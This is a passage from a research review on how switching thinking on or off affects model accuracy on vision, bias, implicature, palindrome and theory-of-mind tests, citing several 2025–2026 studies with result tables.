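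There is little evidence that newer vision models do worse with thinking switched on, as they should if pictures were generally a bad subject for reasoning in words. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which asks about space and position in video, thinking lowered accuracy on questions about what is visible in the current view by an average of one point across nine pairs of models. Accuracy fell in six of the nine pairs, which could easily be chance. When a model had to combine several frames, thinking raised accuracy by 3.9 points. *VisRes Bench* (2025) reports gains from thinking for every model and at every level of its visual reasoning test, where the open models performed close to guessing without thinking.

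Better evidence that language can be a poor medium comes from models that both draw and describe pictures. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) taught such models made-up names for colours, shapes and other visual properties. The models could draw new combinations accurately but were bad at saying what the names meant. One model, Janus-Pro, got its best verbal score on shapes, at about 23%. The information was in the network but didn't reach its text. However, the models had learned the names by drawing, and a colour such as red is easy to name, so the gap may come from their training rather than from any limit on what words can express.

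*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review that extends verbal overshadowing to such models, describes tests in which a model repeatedly captions a picture and redraws it from the caption. Some models drift from the original within a few rounds, while others stay close to it. Captions lose detail, but a model that writes a chain of thought can usually still use the original picture.

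### Thinking on and off in the same model

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest. Newer studies mostly compare the same model with thinking switched on and off. The switch may also change the input format and the output length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning in words.

Thinking can be harmless on tasks that don't require it. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which used 1,037 practice questions from the US law school entrance test, thinking raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points on logical reasoning and by only 0.2 points on reading comprehension.

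Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, started from the result on artificial grammars. They argued that if reasoning disrupts the use of statistical patterns, it should also weaken stereotypes that a model has learned from patterns in its training text. They gave models lists of words about careers and families and had them label each word with a man's or a woman's name. The score is 1 if every label follows the stereotype, 0 if the labels are balanced and −1 if every label goes against it.

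Claude Opus 4.1's average score across fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health fell from 0.589 to 0.181 with thinking on. Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed, from 0.519 to 0.491, and asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step made no difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.413 and o3 scored 0.130, but these are different models.

Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral but tend to appear near bad or good things. Models also link these words with bad or good ones, and thinking didn't significantly weaken the link in any model. So reasoning doesn't suppress learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may instead bring in values from the models' safety training. The answers improved in this case, and if that explanation is right, the drop in bias was neither a failure of language nor overthinking.

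In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models interpret everyday words such as "some" and "or". A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence is literally true even if they all play. With thinking on, 30 of 40 open models interpreted at least one of the two words more literally. Qwen3-32B concluded "not all" from "some" 51 percentage points less often. Four models became less literal, and both versions of DeepSeek-V4 also interpreted "some" less literally.

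Kou and colleagues also cut the model's reasoning short and made it answer at once. Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% when it finished reasoning. The model did drop an alternative it had favoured earlier, as critics of reasoning in words describe. But both readings are acceptable and easy to put into words, and a little reasoning had the opposite effect to a lot, so the change comes from how the model reasons and for how long. Thinking also helped the model work out what people imply in context. Its accuracy at interpreting indirect answers to yes-or-no questions rose by 17.5 points on one test.

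### Spelling and other people's beliefs

Palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, are a test where a model could in principle write out everything that matters in its chain of thought. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings, half English words and half random letters.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
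|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when there were no examples and hurt when there were some, so reasoning in words can't be unsuited to the task itself. The examples gave answers without reasoning, which may have clashed with the thinking mode, though Larni and colleagues didn't test this. With four examples, nearly all the extra errors were palindromes that the model failed to recognise. Another model, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well with and without thinking on this task and three others, where it was already close to perfect.

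Part of the difficulty with spelling arises before a model starts reasoning, because it receives tokens rather than letters. Gemma4-31B, which receives "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared", counted 11 letters in the word instead of ten. Without thinking, models counted the letters correctly in 97.7% of English words that formed a single token, but in only 46.2% of those split into six or more. The same problem may have affected results on the artificial grammars, whose strings are also tokenised.

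The results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, are harder to interpret. In a typical problem, someone leaves the room before an object is moved and so still believes it is in the old place. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two Qwen3 models on three tests. HiToM has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, ToMATO has questions about conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

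| Test | Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Thinking lowered the smaller model's score on HiToM when the questions listed the possible answers, but raised it from 51.0% to 62.9% when they didn't. Gong and colleagues found that models given the list often tried to justify one of the options instead of working through the story. They also found that o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. Asking DeepSeek-V3, which has no thinking mode in this study, to reason briefly raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

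All this suggests overthinking, since a moderate amount of reasoning in words helped. But Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of its chains may have been cut off before reaching an answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking early and made it answer, its score rose to 70.6%. The score may have risen because further thinking would have led the model to wrong answers, or only because it now always had enough tokens left to answer.
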